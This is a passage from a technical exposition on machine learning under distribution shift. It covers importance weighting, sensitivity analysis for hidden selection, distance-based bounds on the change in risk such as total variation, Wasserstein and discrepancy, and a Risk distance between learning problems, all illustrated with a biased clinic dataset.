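because w dη′ = dη. The unknown w appears only in the constant, so the analyst can estimate the rest by averaging v² over the file and v over the target sample. Kimura and Hino note that all such estimates deteriorate when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy they describe builds a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplies the ratios between neighbours.

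### How much do errors in the weights matter?

In their 2008 paper on sample selection bias, Cortes and colleagues compared a learner that uses estimated weights with the same learner using perfect ones. They call a learning method distributionally stable if a small change in the weights changes the loss on any case by at most a constant β times the size of the change in the weights. Kernel methods with a roughness penalty are distributionally stable. Their β is inversely proportional to the penalty, so a heavier penalty makes the learner less sensitive to errors in the weights.

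For weights that come from counting, the target risks of the two predictors then differ, with probability at least 1 − δ, by at most

C b² √(ln(2k/δ) / (p₀N)).

Here N is the size of the unlabelled sample, p₀ the probability of the rarest input in it, k the number of distinct inputs on file, and b the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated. The constant C depends on the loss and the kernel and shrinks as the penalty grows. The key quantity is p₀N, roughly the number of times the rarest input appears in the unlabelled sample. The square root alone bounds the errors in the estimated selection probabilities. With a list of 10,000 patients, both of the clinic's estimates would be within 0.03 of the truth with 95% confidence. The final guarantee is much looser because the factor b² is 25 or more for the clinic. The corresponding bound for kernel mean matching contains the condition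 number of the kernel matrix, which can be very large when many records are similar.

Cortes and colleagues also artificially biased nine regression datasets. Weights estimated from groups of similar records reduced the error on all nine. Kernel mean matching reduced it on five and increased it on four. In one case it increased the error from 0.40 to 0.60 on a normalised scale, although perfect weights would have reduced it to 0.36. For each dataset, they had picked the bias for which perfect weighting helped most, so the experiment favoured correction. They also knew of no principled way to tune kernel mean matching, which gives no weights for held-out records.

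Those guarantees assume bounded weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* drops that assumption and also estimates the weights. For example, if the training inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target density is −ln x, the weight grows without limit near 0, though its mean square is 2. The method first estimates the relative weight, which is bounded, then truncates the estimate and converts it to an ordinary weight. The truncation limit rises as the unlabelled sample grows.

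The main theorem assumes that the relative weight and the true regression curve both lie in the kernel's function space. If all moments of the weight are finite, the regression error shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to the best possible, given enough unlabelled cases. With n labelled records and a relative weight of smoothness ι ≥ ½, the method needs about n^(1+1/(2ι)) unlabelled cases from each distribution. For n = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is a million at ι = ½ and about 32,000 at ι = 1. If only some moments are finite, the bound on the weights' error shrinks only if one of them has order above four.

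The theorem assumes that the kernel's space contains the true curve. In that case, ordinary kernel regression with a suitable penalty already reaches the best rate under bounded weights, so the theorem shows only that estimated weights do little harm where they are least needed. The case where the curve lies outside the space, and weighting could matter most, remains open.

### Leaving out what does not matter

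Weighting can reduce the effective sample size unnecessarily when it corrects for differences unrelated to the response. Suppose that, on top of the age rule, the clinic recorded patients who live nearby four times as often as those who live far away, and that distance were unrelated to both age and disease. There would be no need to correct for distance. If half the patients lived nearby, weights for both factors would have a mean square of 1.5625² = 2.44, and the effective sample size of 1,000 records would be 410, compared with 640 when weighting for age alone.

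*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea. One neural network learns a short summary of the input from labelled training records, a second estimates the weights from the summaries, and a third uses those weights to learn to predict y from the summaries. If the summary keeps all the information in x about y, the weight for a summary is the average of the original weights of all inputs that share it. This averaging leaves the target risk unchanged and can only reduce the variance.

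The weights are also easier to estimate from a low-dimensional summary of the inputs than from all p inputs. For functions of smoothness β, the error bound for weights estimated from all p inputs falls like m^(−β/(2β+p)) with m unlabelled cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a summary of dimension d, d replaces p in the exponent. With β = 1, halving the bound takes 16 times as many cases when d is 2, and about four million times as many when p is 20.

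These rates require weights bounded above and away from zero, and a learned summary that keeps all relevant information. The second condition is hard to check, because a feature that hardly varies in the available sample may matter a good deal in the target population. In experiments on two simulated and four real datasets, the method was the most accurate of four variants on all six. On one simulated dataset, accuracy was 82% with weights computed from the full input, 85% with no weights and 91% with the new method. In image recognition with networks already trained on a large image collection, however, Jiao and colleagues report that the method was less accurate than all ten alternatives, including training without any correction, on three of four target collections. The experiments also used flattened weights, whereas the rates are for full ones.

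### Networks that fit every record

Weights can also lose their effect entirely. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained neural networks with class weights in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights clearly affected the networks early in training, but for most ratios the effect disappeared after enough passes through the data. An L2 penalty, which keeps a network's parameters small, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

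The reason is that a network that classifies every training record correctly has no compromise left to make. Under the logistic loss, a record on the right side of the boundary by a margin m contributes about e^(−m), and a weight w turns this into

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore acts like a reduction of the margin by 5.5. Training keeps increasing the margins, so this fixed amount matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, using margins and the implicit bias of gradient descent, its tendency to prefer some perfect fits over others. Their account narrowed the finding from deep learning in general to networks that separate the training data. The penalty matters because it stops the margins from growing without limit.

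Weights would still affect a network trained on the clinic's records, because patients of the same age have different diagnoses and no network could fit every record. Theory for weighted networks of limited size, such as the 2026 bound for several sources, also concerns networks that may not be able to fit all their data. When a network does fit every record, the sampling bias still matters, because the network has little to learn from where records are sparse, and weights cannot add data.

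### What no weight can repair

If the clinic has no records of older patients, no weight can make up for them, but the clinic can at least detect the gap from unlabelled data. Every younger patient then has weight 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the average weight on file is 0.5, the share of the population that the file covers, instead of 1. Scaling the weights to average 1, as kernel mean matching nearly does, hides the gap. The clinic can only bound the risk of always-0 between 0.10 and 0.60. A second file that covers the older patients would close the gap. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) proves that, under the several-sample model, the learning rate is the same as without selection bias.

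Selection on the response is worse, because it can't be detected even from unlabelled data. In the earlier example, the disease keeps older patients at home, so one third of the older patients on file are ill instead of 90%. The clinic compares the file with its patient list and computes weights by age, about 0.58 for younger patients and 3.46 for older ones. The weighted file has the right mix of ages, but the risks estimated from it are still wrong.

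| Predictor | True risk | Risk on file | Risk after weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| always-0 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| predict-x | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

For predict-x, weighting more than doubles the error, because it gives more influence to the group whose disease rate is distorted.

The clinic could not have detected the problem with any test on these data. A population in which one third of older patients are ill, with recording that depends only on age, would produce the same file and the same patient list. No amount of unlabelled target data can therefore check the covariate shift assumption, but a few target responses can. If the clinic examined twenty older patients chosen at random, it would expect to find about 7 ill if recording depends only on age, and about 18 under the other explanation.

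### Putting a limit on the unseen selection

When no target responses are available, an analyst can assume a limit on how strongly selection depends on the response and prepare for the worst case within it. This approach is known as sensitivity analysis. Sahoo and colleagues express the limit as a number Γ ≥ 1, such that for every x and y

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ.

Selection may depend on x in any way, but Γ limits how much it can also depend on the response. When Γ = 1, selection depends only on x, which is covariate shift. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each response given x in the target is within a factor Γ of its probability in the sample. If one third of the sampled people with a given x are ill and Γ = 2, the true rate for that x is between one sixth and two thirds.

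The learner chooses the predictor with the lowest risk under the worst target law that these limits allow. That law gives the largest losses at each x a weight of Γ and the others a weight of 1/Γ. For the weights to average 1, the large ones must fall on a share 1/(Γ + 1) of the cases, so with Γ = 2 the worst third count double and the rest count half. Sahoo and colleagues use a result of Rockafellar and Uryasev to turn this into an ordinary minimisation over the training law, in which the learner fits a second function α(x) alongside h. The new loss is

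ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) α + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(ℓ − α, 0),

where α(x) marks the point above which a loss counts as large. If the class of predictors is flexible enough, the solution does not depend on the target's input distribution, so the learner does not need to know it.

Under the 0-1 loss, this changes nothing for a learner who can choose an answer for each age group separately. The answer that is wrong more often in the sample also has the higher worst-case error, so the learner keeps the majority answer. Probability forecasts do change, and the table shows the ones with the lowest worst-case squared error when Γ is 2.

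| Group | Disease rate on file | Possible true rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| younger | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.40 |
| older, recording by age only | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.80 |
| older, ill patients stay at home | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.67 | 0.50 |

In the last row the true rate of 0.90 lies outside the assumed range, but the cautious forecast still has an expected squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for a forecast of one third. The cautious forecast does worse when there is no hidden selection. For the younger patients, whose true rate is 0.20, it raises the expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.20.

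Sahoo and colleagues contrast their limit with the more common kind, which restricts how far the whole joint distribution may move. The clinic's age-based recording would need a Γ of 2.5 under the common limit, because older patients enter with probability 0.2 and patients overall with probability 0.5. Under their limit, a Γ of 1 is enough, since the clinic can see everyone's age. They tested both limits on predicting the length of stay in intensive care and on transferring a model of mental health from the online Household Pulse Survey to a telephone survey with a higher response rate. Their conditional limit gave better trade-offs between accuracy on the training and target distributions in both tests.

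Γ has to come from knowledge of how people enter the sample, because the file does not determine it. A realistic value may be too large to be useful. When the disease keeps older patients at home, healthy older patients enter the sample with probability 0.9 and older patients overall with probability 0.135, so Γ must be at least 6.7. The disease rate could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.90 among older patients and from 0.03 to 0.88 among younger ones, and the cautious forecast is 0.5 for both.

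## Which distances between distributions bound the change in risk?

Reweighting requires the importance weights, and sensitivity analysis requires a bound on how strongly selection depends on the response. An analyst who has neither may still have some idea of how far apart the training and target distributions are. For many distances between probability distributions, a value for the distance gives a bound on the change in risk. Some of these distances depend only on the two distributions, while others also depend on which cases resemble each other, or on the loss and the predictor class.

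### Total variation

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two laws give to any one event:

TV(η, η′) = sup |η(A) − η′(A)| over all events A.

In the clinic, the two distributions differ most on the event that a patient is younger. It has probability 0.8 on file and 0.5 in the population, so the distance is 0.30. Half the sum of the absolute differences over the four kinds of patient is also (0.24 + 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.27)/2 = 0.30.

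Domain adaptation is the machine-learning name for training on one distribution, the source, and predicting under another, the target. If the loss lies between 0 and M, no predictor's risk can change by more than M × TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two. The biased sampling moves 0.30 of the probability from some cases to others, and the risk changes most if the loss is M on the cases that gain probability and 0 on those that lose it, or the reverse. The source risk of always-0 is 0.34, so its target risk is at most 0.34 + 0.30 = 0.64. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, state the bound with the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, so their limit is 0.94.

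The bound is often loose because it holds for every predictor. Like the limit of 0.30 from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it allows for patterns of error that no predictor in H has.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

The chi-squared divergence of the training law from the target law is the average of (g − 1)² under the target law, which is the variance of the sampling density g. In the clinic, this divergence is 0.36. Its square root, 0.6, is the factor sd(g) in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the change in risk.

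The chi-squared divergence changes if we swap the two laws. The divergence of the target law from the training law is the average of (w − 1)² over the file, or 0.5625. The change in risk is then at most √0.5625 = 0.75 times the standard deviation of the loss on file, which the clinic can estimate from its own records. For always-0 that standard deviation is 0.47, so its target risk is at most 0.34 + 0.36 = 0.70.

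Rényi divergences form a family with an order α above 1:

D_α(η‖η′) = ln E_η′[w^α] / (α − 1).

Order 2 is the logarithm of the mean squared weight, here ln 1.5625 = 0.45. As α grows, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest weight, ln 2.5 = 0.92. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

R_η(h) ≤ [exp(D_α) × R_η′(h)]^((α−1)/α).

For always-0, the bound is 0.73 at order 2 and 0.85 at infinite order, both worse than the total variation bound. But this bound multiplies the training risk instead of adding to it, which helps with predictors that are almost never wrong. For a predictor that erred on one training record in a thousand, the bound on target risk would be 0.301 with total variation, 0.04 at order 2 and 0.0025 at infinite order. However, all these divergences of the target from the training distribution are infinite when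 the target contains cases that never occur in training.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Suppose a clinic replaces its thermometer with one that always reads 0.05 degrees higher, and both thermometers have readings spaced 0.1 degrees apart. No new reading ever equals an old one, so the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of readings is 1, the maximum, and no importance weights exist. Yet a sensible predictor should work about as well as before.

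To take account of similar cases, we can match the cases of one law with those of the other. A coupling is a joint distribution whose two marginals are the two given laws, so it is a plan for such a matching. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between matched cases that any coupling achieves:

W₁(η, η′) = inf ∫ d(z, z′) π(dz × dz′) over all couplings π.

Matching each old reading with the new reading 0.05 degrees higher shows that the distance between the thermometers is at most 0.05.

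In the clinic, the best coupling matches 70% of the records with identical patients and the other 30%, all from younger patients, with older patients. If we compare only ages and put the two age groups at distance 1, W₁ is 0.30. If a different diagnosis also adds 1, W₁ is 0.51, because 21% of the pairs must differ in diagnosis too. If any two different kinds of patient are at distance 1, W₁ is the total variation distance.

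If the loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance, the losses in a matched pair differ by at most K times their distance. Averaging over the pairs gives

|R_η′(h) − R_η(h)| ≤ K × W₁(η, η′).

Under covariate shift we can apply this bound to the inputs alone, using the expected loss at each input. For the predictor that always answers 0, that loss is 0.2 for younger patients and 0.9 for older ones, so K is 0.7 and the bound is 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21, which equals the actual change in risk. With many inputs the bound is usually looser, because K is the steepest slope of the expected loss anywhere. Under the 0-1 loss there is often no finite K, because the expected loss jumps where a predictor switches from one answer to the other.

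*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the change in risk by the sum of two parts. The first is the change in each class's share times the training risk on that class, and the second is K times the average Wasserstein distance within classes. The ill make up 34% of the people on file and 55% of the population, which adds 0.21 to the bound for always-0. The second part is zero because the loss of always-0 does not depend on age once we fix the diagnosis. The bound on its risk is therefore 0.55, which equals the true risk. For predict-x, the bound is 0.48 and the true risk is 0.15.

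### The largest risk gap and the discrepancy

The tightest distance for a given class is the largest change in risk itself. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, call it the Y-discrepancy:

disc_Y = sup |R_η′(h) − R_η(h)| over h in H.

This is the quantity Δ from the excess-risk inequality, and for the clinic's four predictors it is 0.21. It cannot exceed total variation when the loss is at most 1, because total variation allows for every possible pattern of errors. But measuring it requires responses from the target, and an analyst with many of those could train on them instead.

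The discrepancy of Mansour and colleagues avoids this by replacing the response with the prediction of a second predictor. It is the largest value, over all pairs h and h′ in H, of

|E_η′[ℓ(h′(x), h(x))] − E_η[ℓ(h′(x), h(x))]|.

Under the 0-1 loss, the discrepancy is the largest change, between the file and the population, in how often two predictors disagree. Always-0 and predict-x disagree about the older patients, who are 20% of the file and 50% of the population, so the discrepancy is 0.30. This is larger than the risk gap of 0.21, but it depends only on the inputs.

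If H contains only the two constants, however, the discrepancy is 0, because their predictions differ for every patient under both distributions. The largest risk gap is still 0.21, and the learner still picks the worse constant. A small discrepancy is therefore useful only if some predictor in H predicts the response well.

With that condition, the discrepancy can also limit how much the learned predictor changes. Mansour and colleagues compare two kernel predictors trained with a roughness penalty, one on the source sample and one on a target sample. If H contains the true labelling function, their losses on any case differ by at most a constant times the square root of the ratio of the discrepancy to the penalty's weight.

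### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add a term for how well one predictor can do under both laws. Their class-based divergence d is twice the discrepancy under the 0-1 loss, so half of it is 0.30 in the clinic. Let h* be the predictor in H with the smallest sum of training and target risk, and let λ be that sum. Here h* is predict-x and λ = 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33. The bound is

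R_η(h) ≤ R_η′(h) + ½d + λ.

For always-0 it gives 0.34 + 0.30 + 0.33 = 0.97, while the true target risk is 0.55. The proof has three steps, and we can follow the loss of accuracy through them:

1. The target risk of always-0 is at most that of predict-x plus the share of target patients on whom the two disagree, 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65.
2. That share is at most the share on file plus half the divergence, 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.
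3. The share on file is at most the sum of the two training risks, 0.34 + 0.18 = 0.52.

The second step is exact. The first overshoots by 0.10 because predict-x is wrong about the older patients who are well, while always-0 is right about them. The third overshoots by 0.32 because both predictors are wrong about the younger patients who are ill, who make up 16% of the file and are counted twice.

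In this example, the joint error λ accounts for most of the bound's looseness, and it consists entirely of noise that no predictor could avoid. If all older patients were ill and all younger ones well, λ would be 0 and the bound would be 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, exactly the target risk of always-0.

Mansour and colleagues replace the two training risks, which include noise, with disagreements between predictors. Their bound adds the lowest target risk in H (0.15), the share of the file on which h disagrees with the best training predictor (0.20), the discrepancy (0.30), and the share of the file on which the best training and best target predictors disagree (0), for a total of 0.65. In general, either bound can be tighter. Plain total variation gives 0.64 here, and the class-based divergence doesn't improve on it because with two age groups it is no smaller than total variation. The class-based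 version is useful when total variation is close to 1, as with the two thermometers.

### When the inputs match and prediction still fails

The analyst can measure the training risk and, given unlabelled target data, the divergence, but cannot measure λ. It isn't safe to assume that λ is small, because it can be large even when the divergence is 0. In the earlier example of pure concept shift, the file has the right mix of ages, so every distance between the input distributions is 0, but only a third of its older patients are ill. Always-0 has the lowest training risk of the four predictors, 0.27, but its target risk is 0.55. Only λ, which is 0.58, indicates that the target risk may be this high.

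Even under covariate shift, a small divergence does not guarantee a small change in risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place many points at equal steps along a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with response 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points, all with response 1. H contains the threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs under both laws. The divergence can be made as small as we like, because every interval contains nearly the same share of odd and even points. Yet a rule in H that fits the training sample perfectly is wrong about nearly every target case.

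No other method avoids this problem, because the learner would have received the same data if the even points had response 0. Whatever it predicts, its errors under the two possibilities add up to 1. The general theorem is that, for every finite sample size and every learner without target responses, some labelling consistent with covariate shift makes the target error at least one half with probability at least one half. A companion theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough when the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, but covariate shift cannot replace either of them.

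The same paper describes two tasks that give the learner identical training data. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and their responses are 0 in a short stretch near the right end and 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie in an even shorter strip beyond that stretch. Unweighted threshold learning predicts 0 in the strip, while weighting the learner to favour the strip makes it predict 1. Reweighting therefore cuts the target error from 1 to almost 0 if the target responses are 1, but raises it from 0 to almost 1 if they are 0.

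These results are consistent with exact weights removing the bias under covariate shift. No weights exist in the odd-and-even construction. Even when weights exist, a large input space can make the data requirements impractical. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of cases needed grows without limit as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions. Most of those cases can be unlabelled cases from the target.

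The theorems matter for a popular technique, which trains a neural network to transform the inputs so that source and target look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this does harm. The source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with response 1 above −½. The target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with response 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both. The transformation shifts the source up by 1 and the target down by 1. Both become uniform between 0 and 1, but the source has response 1 in the upper half and the target in the lower half. Every predictor's two errors now sum to 1, so a predictor that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target. The transformation has reduced the divergence to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1.

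Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the joint error of such methods when the class shares differ. The clinic illustrates a rough version of this limit. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution on file and in the population, a predictor that uses them labels the same share of patients ill in both. The true shares are 0.34 and 0.55, so its error rates on the two must sum to at least 0.21. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) makes the related point that a classifier can fail on the target despite a low class-based divergence when the classes are imbalanced.

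### Estimating the distances

A distance is useful in practice only if we can estimate it from samples. Counting works for the clinic's two age groups, but two finite samples of a continuous measurement typically share no values, even when they come from the same distribution. The total variation distance between the samples is then 1, however large they are. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions. Divergences based on the weights have the same problem.

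| Quantity | Clinic | Data needed from the target | Error with n cases from each law |
|---|---|---|---|
| total variation | 0.30 | inputs, under covariate shift | no general guarantee |
| chi-squared, training from target | 0.36 | inputs, under covariate shift | no general guarantee |
| Wasserstein, ages only | 0.30 | inputs | about n^(−1/k) for k > 2 inputs |
| discrepancy | 0.30 | inputs | about √(log n / n) |
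| largest risk gap | 0.21 | inputs and responses | about √(log n / n) |
| joint error λ | 0.33 | inputs and responses | about √(log n / n) |

The Wasserstein rate is a classical result for bounded inputs. With 20 input variables, halving the error takes about a million times as many cases. The last three rates hold for classes of limited richness. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases to which the class can assign every combination of two answers. The clinic's four predictors have a VC dimension of 2. With 10,000 cases from each distribution, the lemma that Ben-David and colleagues use guarantees with 95% confidence that half the true divergence is at most 0.10 above its estimate. Mansour and colleagues instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random noise on the actual sample. *A survey on domain adaptation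 theory* (2020) treats this as one of the main differences between the two approaches.

Restricting a distance to a class makes it easier to estimate, because there are fewer events to check. Using the true response gives a tighter bound (0.21 instead of 0.30) but makes the distance harder to estimate, because it requires target responses, the data the analyst is least likely to have.

Even with plenty of data, the discrepancy may be hard to compute, since it requires searching over all pairs of predictors. One can instead train a classifier to tell the two samples apart, as when estimating weights. In the clinic, the best rule assigns younger patients to the file and older ones to the patient list. It misclassifies 20% of the file and 50% of the list, so half the divergence is 1 − (0.20 + 0.50) = 0.30. For most classes, finding the best such classifier is intractable, so in practice people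 use a good one and may underestimate the divergence.

Estimates of this kind can also guide how much old data to keep. Mohri and Muñoz Medina consider a distribution that drifts, with a Y-discrepancy of at most Δ between one time step and the next. Keeping older records reduces noise but adds bias. For a class of VC dimension v, the best window of recent records has a length of order (v/Δ²)^(1/3) and leaves an excess risk of order (vΔ)^(1/3). With v = 2 and Δ = 0.001, that is roughly 126 records and an excess risk of about 0.13, ignoring constants.

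### Localised discrepancies

The discrepancy is a supremum over all pairs of predictors, including those that no sensible learner would choose. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, restrict it to predictors whose training risk is at most r. They prove that the bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds for those predictors if r exceeds λ.

Suppose the true rule is a threshold at ½, the training inputs are uniform within 0.05 of it, and the target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The ordinary discrepancy is 0.90, and it stays 0.90 if the training and target distributions are swapped. The localised discrepancy is 0 for any r below ¼, because a threshold that does well so close to the boundary does even better on the target inputs. After the swap, it is 0.18 at r = 0.01. Unlike the ordinary discrepancy, the localised one therefore shows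 which direction of transfer is easier, as the transfer exponent does.

In the clinic, setting r just above 0.33 leaves only predict-x, whose training risk is 0.18. The discrepancy term vanishes, so the bound for predict-x falls from 0.81 to 0.51, but λ does not change and the true risk is only 0.15. Choosing r also requires some idea of λ, which nobody can compute without target responses. Zhang, Long and colleagues recommend a larger r as safer. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) objects that local discrepancies cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation.

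Another kind of localisation fixes one trained classifier and measures how much more often the others disagree with it under the target law than under the training law. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that computing the ordinary discrepancy is hard in general and give the first provably efficient tests for the localised kind. Their learner trains a classifier, examines unlabelled target cases, and either accepts the classifier or declines to predict. It must accept with high probability if the input distributions are equal, and if it accepts, the target error is close to λ or lower. When every predictor in the class lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under the training law, the test compares the training and target averages of the classifier's output multiplied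 by simple polynomials of the inputs.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) studies tests of whether two distributions are indistinguishable by a restricted set of functions, which is often all that a predictor class requires. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) starts with a predictor whose errors on the training distribution are nearly uncorrelated with every function in a class. A test on unlabelled data then either detects that the distributions differ or certifies that the discrepancy around that predictor is small.

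A learner needs only the differences between predictors' risks to choose among them. In *Regularized Transport Weights*, Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) therefore define a distance under covariate shift as the largest change in the difference between two predictors' risks. They prove that this distance bounds the excess target risk, apart from a term for noise. If H contains only always-0 and predict-x, their risks change by −0.21 and +0.03, so the distance is 0.24, while the older bound, 2Δ, is 0.42. Unlike Δ, the new distance ignores any change in risk that is the same for all predictors.

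If the expected losses have limited slope, Guo and colleagues bound this distance by a transport cost, which is again defined using couplings. Their method matches weighted training records with unlabelled target cases, penalises uneven weights, and chooses a few target cases for people to label. On three image-recognition tasks, labelling 50 images from a pool of 52,252 target images raised accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points over training on the source alone.

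## How can the distance between two learning problems be defined?

Total variation, the Wasserstein distance and the discrepancy compare two probability distributions under the same loss and predictor class. In practice, people often change more than the distribution. The clinic might train on its biased file, replace the loss it cares about with one that is easier to minimise, and leave out a predictor it would never use. Mémoli and colleagues therefore define the Risk distance between whole problems P = (X, Y, η, ℓ, H), which may differ in all five parts at once.

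The main reason to define a distance, rather than just a dissimilarity score, is the triangle inequality. The distance from P to P″ is at most the distance from P to P′ plus the distance from P′ to P″. If one result bounds the effect of biased sampling and another bounds the effect of a substitute loss, the sum of the two bounds therefore limits their combined effect. Results about a single kind of change usually can't be added this way, because each measures the damage on its own scale.

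### The four older distances

In 1914 Felix Hausdorff defined a distance between two sets of points in the same space. It can be described using correspondences, which are matchings that give every point in each set at least one partner in the other. The Hausdorff distance is the longest gap between partners in the correspondence that makes this gap as short as possible. For the sets {0, 10} and {1, 10, 12} on a line, the best correspondence pairs 0 with 1, and 10 with both 10 and 12, so the distance is 2.

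The Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which Edwards discovered in 1975 and Gromov later rediscovered, can compare spaces that have no points in common. Because the distance between a point in one space and its partner in the other is then undefined, it compares distances within one space with the corresponding distances within the other and takes half the largest difference. For example, if one space consists of two towns 1 km apart and the other of two towns 3 km apart, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance is half of 3 − 1, or 1 km, wherever the towns are.

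The Wasserstein distance changes Hausdorff's in another way, replacing the correspondence with a coupling and the worst gap with an average one. Mémoli's Gromov–Wasserstein distance combines this change with Gromov's. If half the people in each space live in each town, two people chosen at random live in different towns half the time. The average difference is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 km, and the distance is half of that, 0.5 km.

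| | Objects in one common space | Objects in separate spaces |
|---|---|---|
| correspondence, worst gap | Hausdorff | Gromov–Hausdorff |
| coupling, average gap | Wasserstein | Gromov–Wasserstein |

Comparing two learning problems requires both kinds of matching. A coupling matches their cases, which have probabilities, but the predictors must be matched by a correspondence because they have none. The loss takes the place of the distance inside each space. Losses can be compared even when the problems have different inputs and responses, because a predictor's loss on a case is a non-negative number in both.

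Lucien Le Cam had already defined a similar distance between statistical experiments. An experiment is a family of probability distributions, one for each possible value of the unknown parameter. It does not specify a loss, a predictor class or how common each response is, so Le Cam's distance does not reflect changes in these.

### The Risk distance

For two problems P and P′, the definition has five steps.

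1. Choose a coupling γ of the two laws η and η′, which matches cases (x, y) of P with cases (x′, y′) of P′.
2. Choose a correspondence R between the predictor classes H and H′.
3. For every matched pair of predictors (h, h′), compute the average gap between their losses on matched cases.
4. Take the largest of these averages. This is the risk distortion of R and γ.
5. Find the smallest distortion that any choice of R and γ can achieve, or approach.

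In one formula,

d_R(P, P′) = inf over γ and R of sup over (h, h′) in R of ∫ |ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ′(h′(x′), y′)| dγ.

We must use the same coupling for every pair of predictors, so we cannot match the cases in one way to suit always-0 and in another way to suit predict-x.

The distance has the units of the loss. Doubling both losses doubles the distance, and adding a constant α to the loss of one problem gives a new problem at distance exactly α from the original, although the ranking of predictors stays the same. Mémoli and colleagues accept this because adding α also raises the constrained Bayes risk by α. They advise choosing a loss with meaningful units, or normalising it first, for example by subtracting the Bayes risk.

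### The clinic's two problems

Let P be the clinic's problem under the target law and P′ the same problem under the training law, with all four predictors in both. Under the 0-1 loss, the losses of two predictors differ by 1 if exactly one predictor is wrong and by 0 otherwise, so the average gap is the probability that exactly one is wrong. This probability is at least the difference between their risks, so comparing risks is a quick way to rule out bad matchings.

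| Target predictor (risk) | always-0 on file (0.34) | always-1 on file (0.66) | predict-x on file (0.18) | opposite-of-x on file (0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-0 (0.55) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| always-1 (0.45) | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| predict-x (0.15) | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| opposite-of-x (0.85) | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

Only four entries are below 0.19. They pair always-0 with always-1, always-1 with always-0, and each of the other two predictors with itself. Any other correspondence contains a pair whose entry is at least 0.19.

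The remaining step is to match the cases. In the next table, each row is a patient from the target distribution, each column is a record from the training distribution, and each entry is the probability that the coupling assigns to that pair.

| | younger, well | younger, ill | older, well | older, ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| younger, well | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| younger, ill | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |
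| older, well | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| older, ill | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 |

Always-0 is wrong about patients who are ill, and its partner always-1 is wrong about records of people who are well. Their losses therefore differ when the patient and the record have the same diagnosis, which has probability 0.13 + 0.02 = 0.15. The probability is the same when always-1 is applied to patients and its partner always-0 to records. Predict-x is wrong about younger people who are ill and older people who are well, so its losses differ when exactly one of the patient and the record belongs to these groups, which has probability 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. Predict-the-opposite-of-x is wrong exactly when predict-x is right, so its losses also differ with probability 0.15.

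No other coupling does better. Under this matching of predictors, the cases fall into four groups, according to whether always-0 (or, on file, its partner always-1) is wrong and whether predict-x is wrong.

| Constant predictor | Predict-x | Share under the target law | Share on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| right | wrong | 0.05 | 0.16 |
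| wrong | right | 0.45 | 0.64 |

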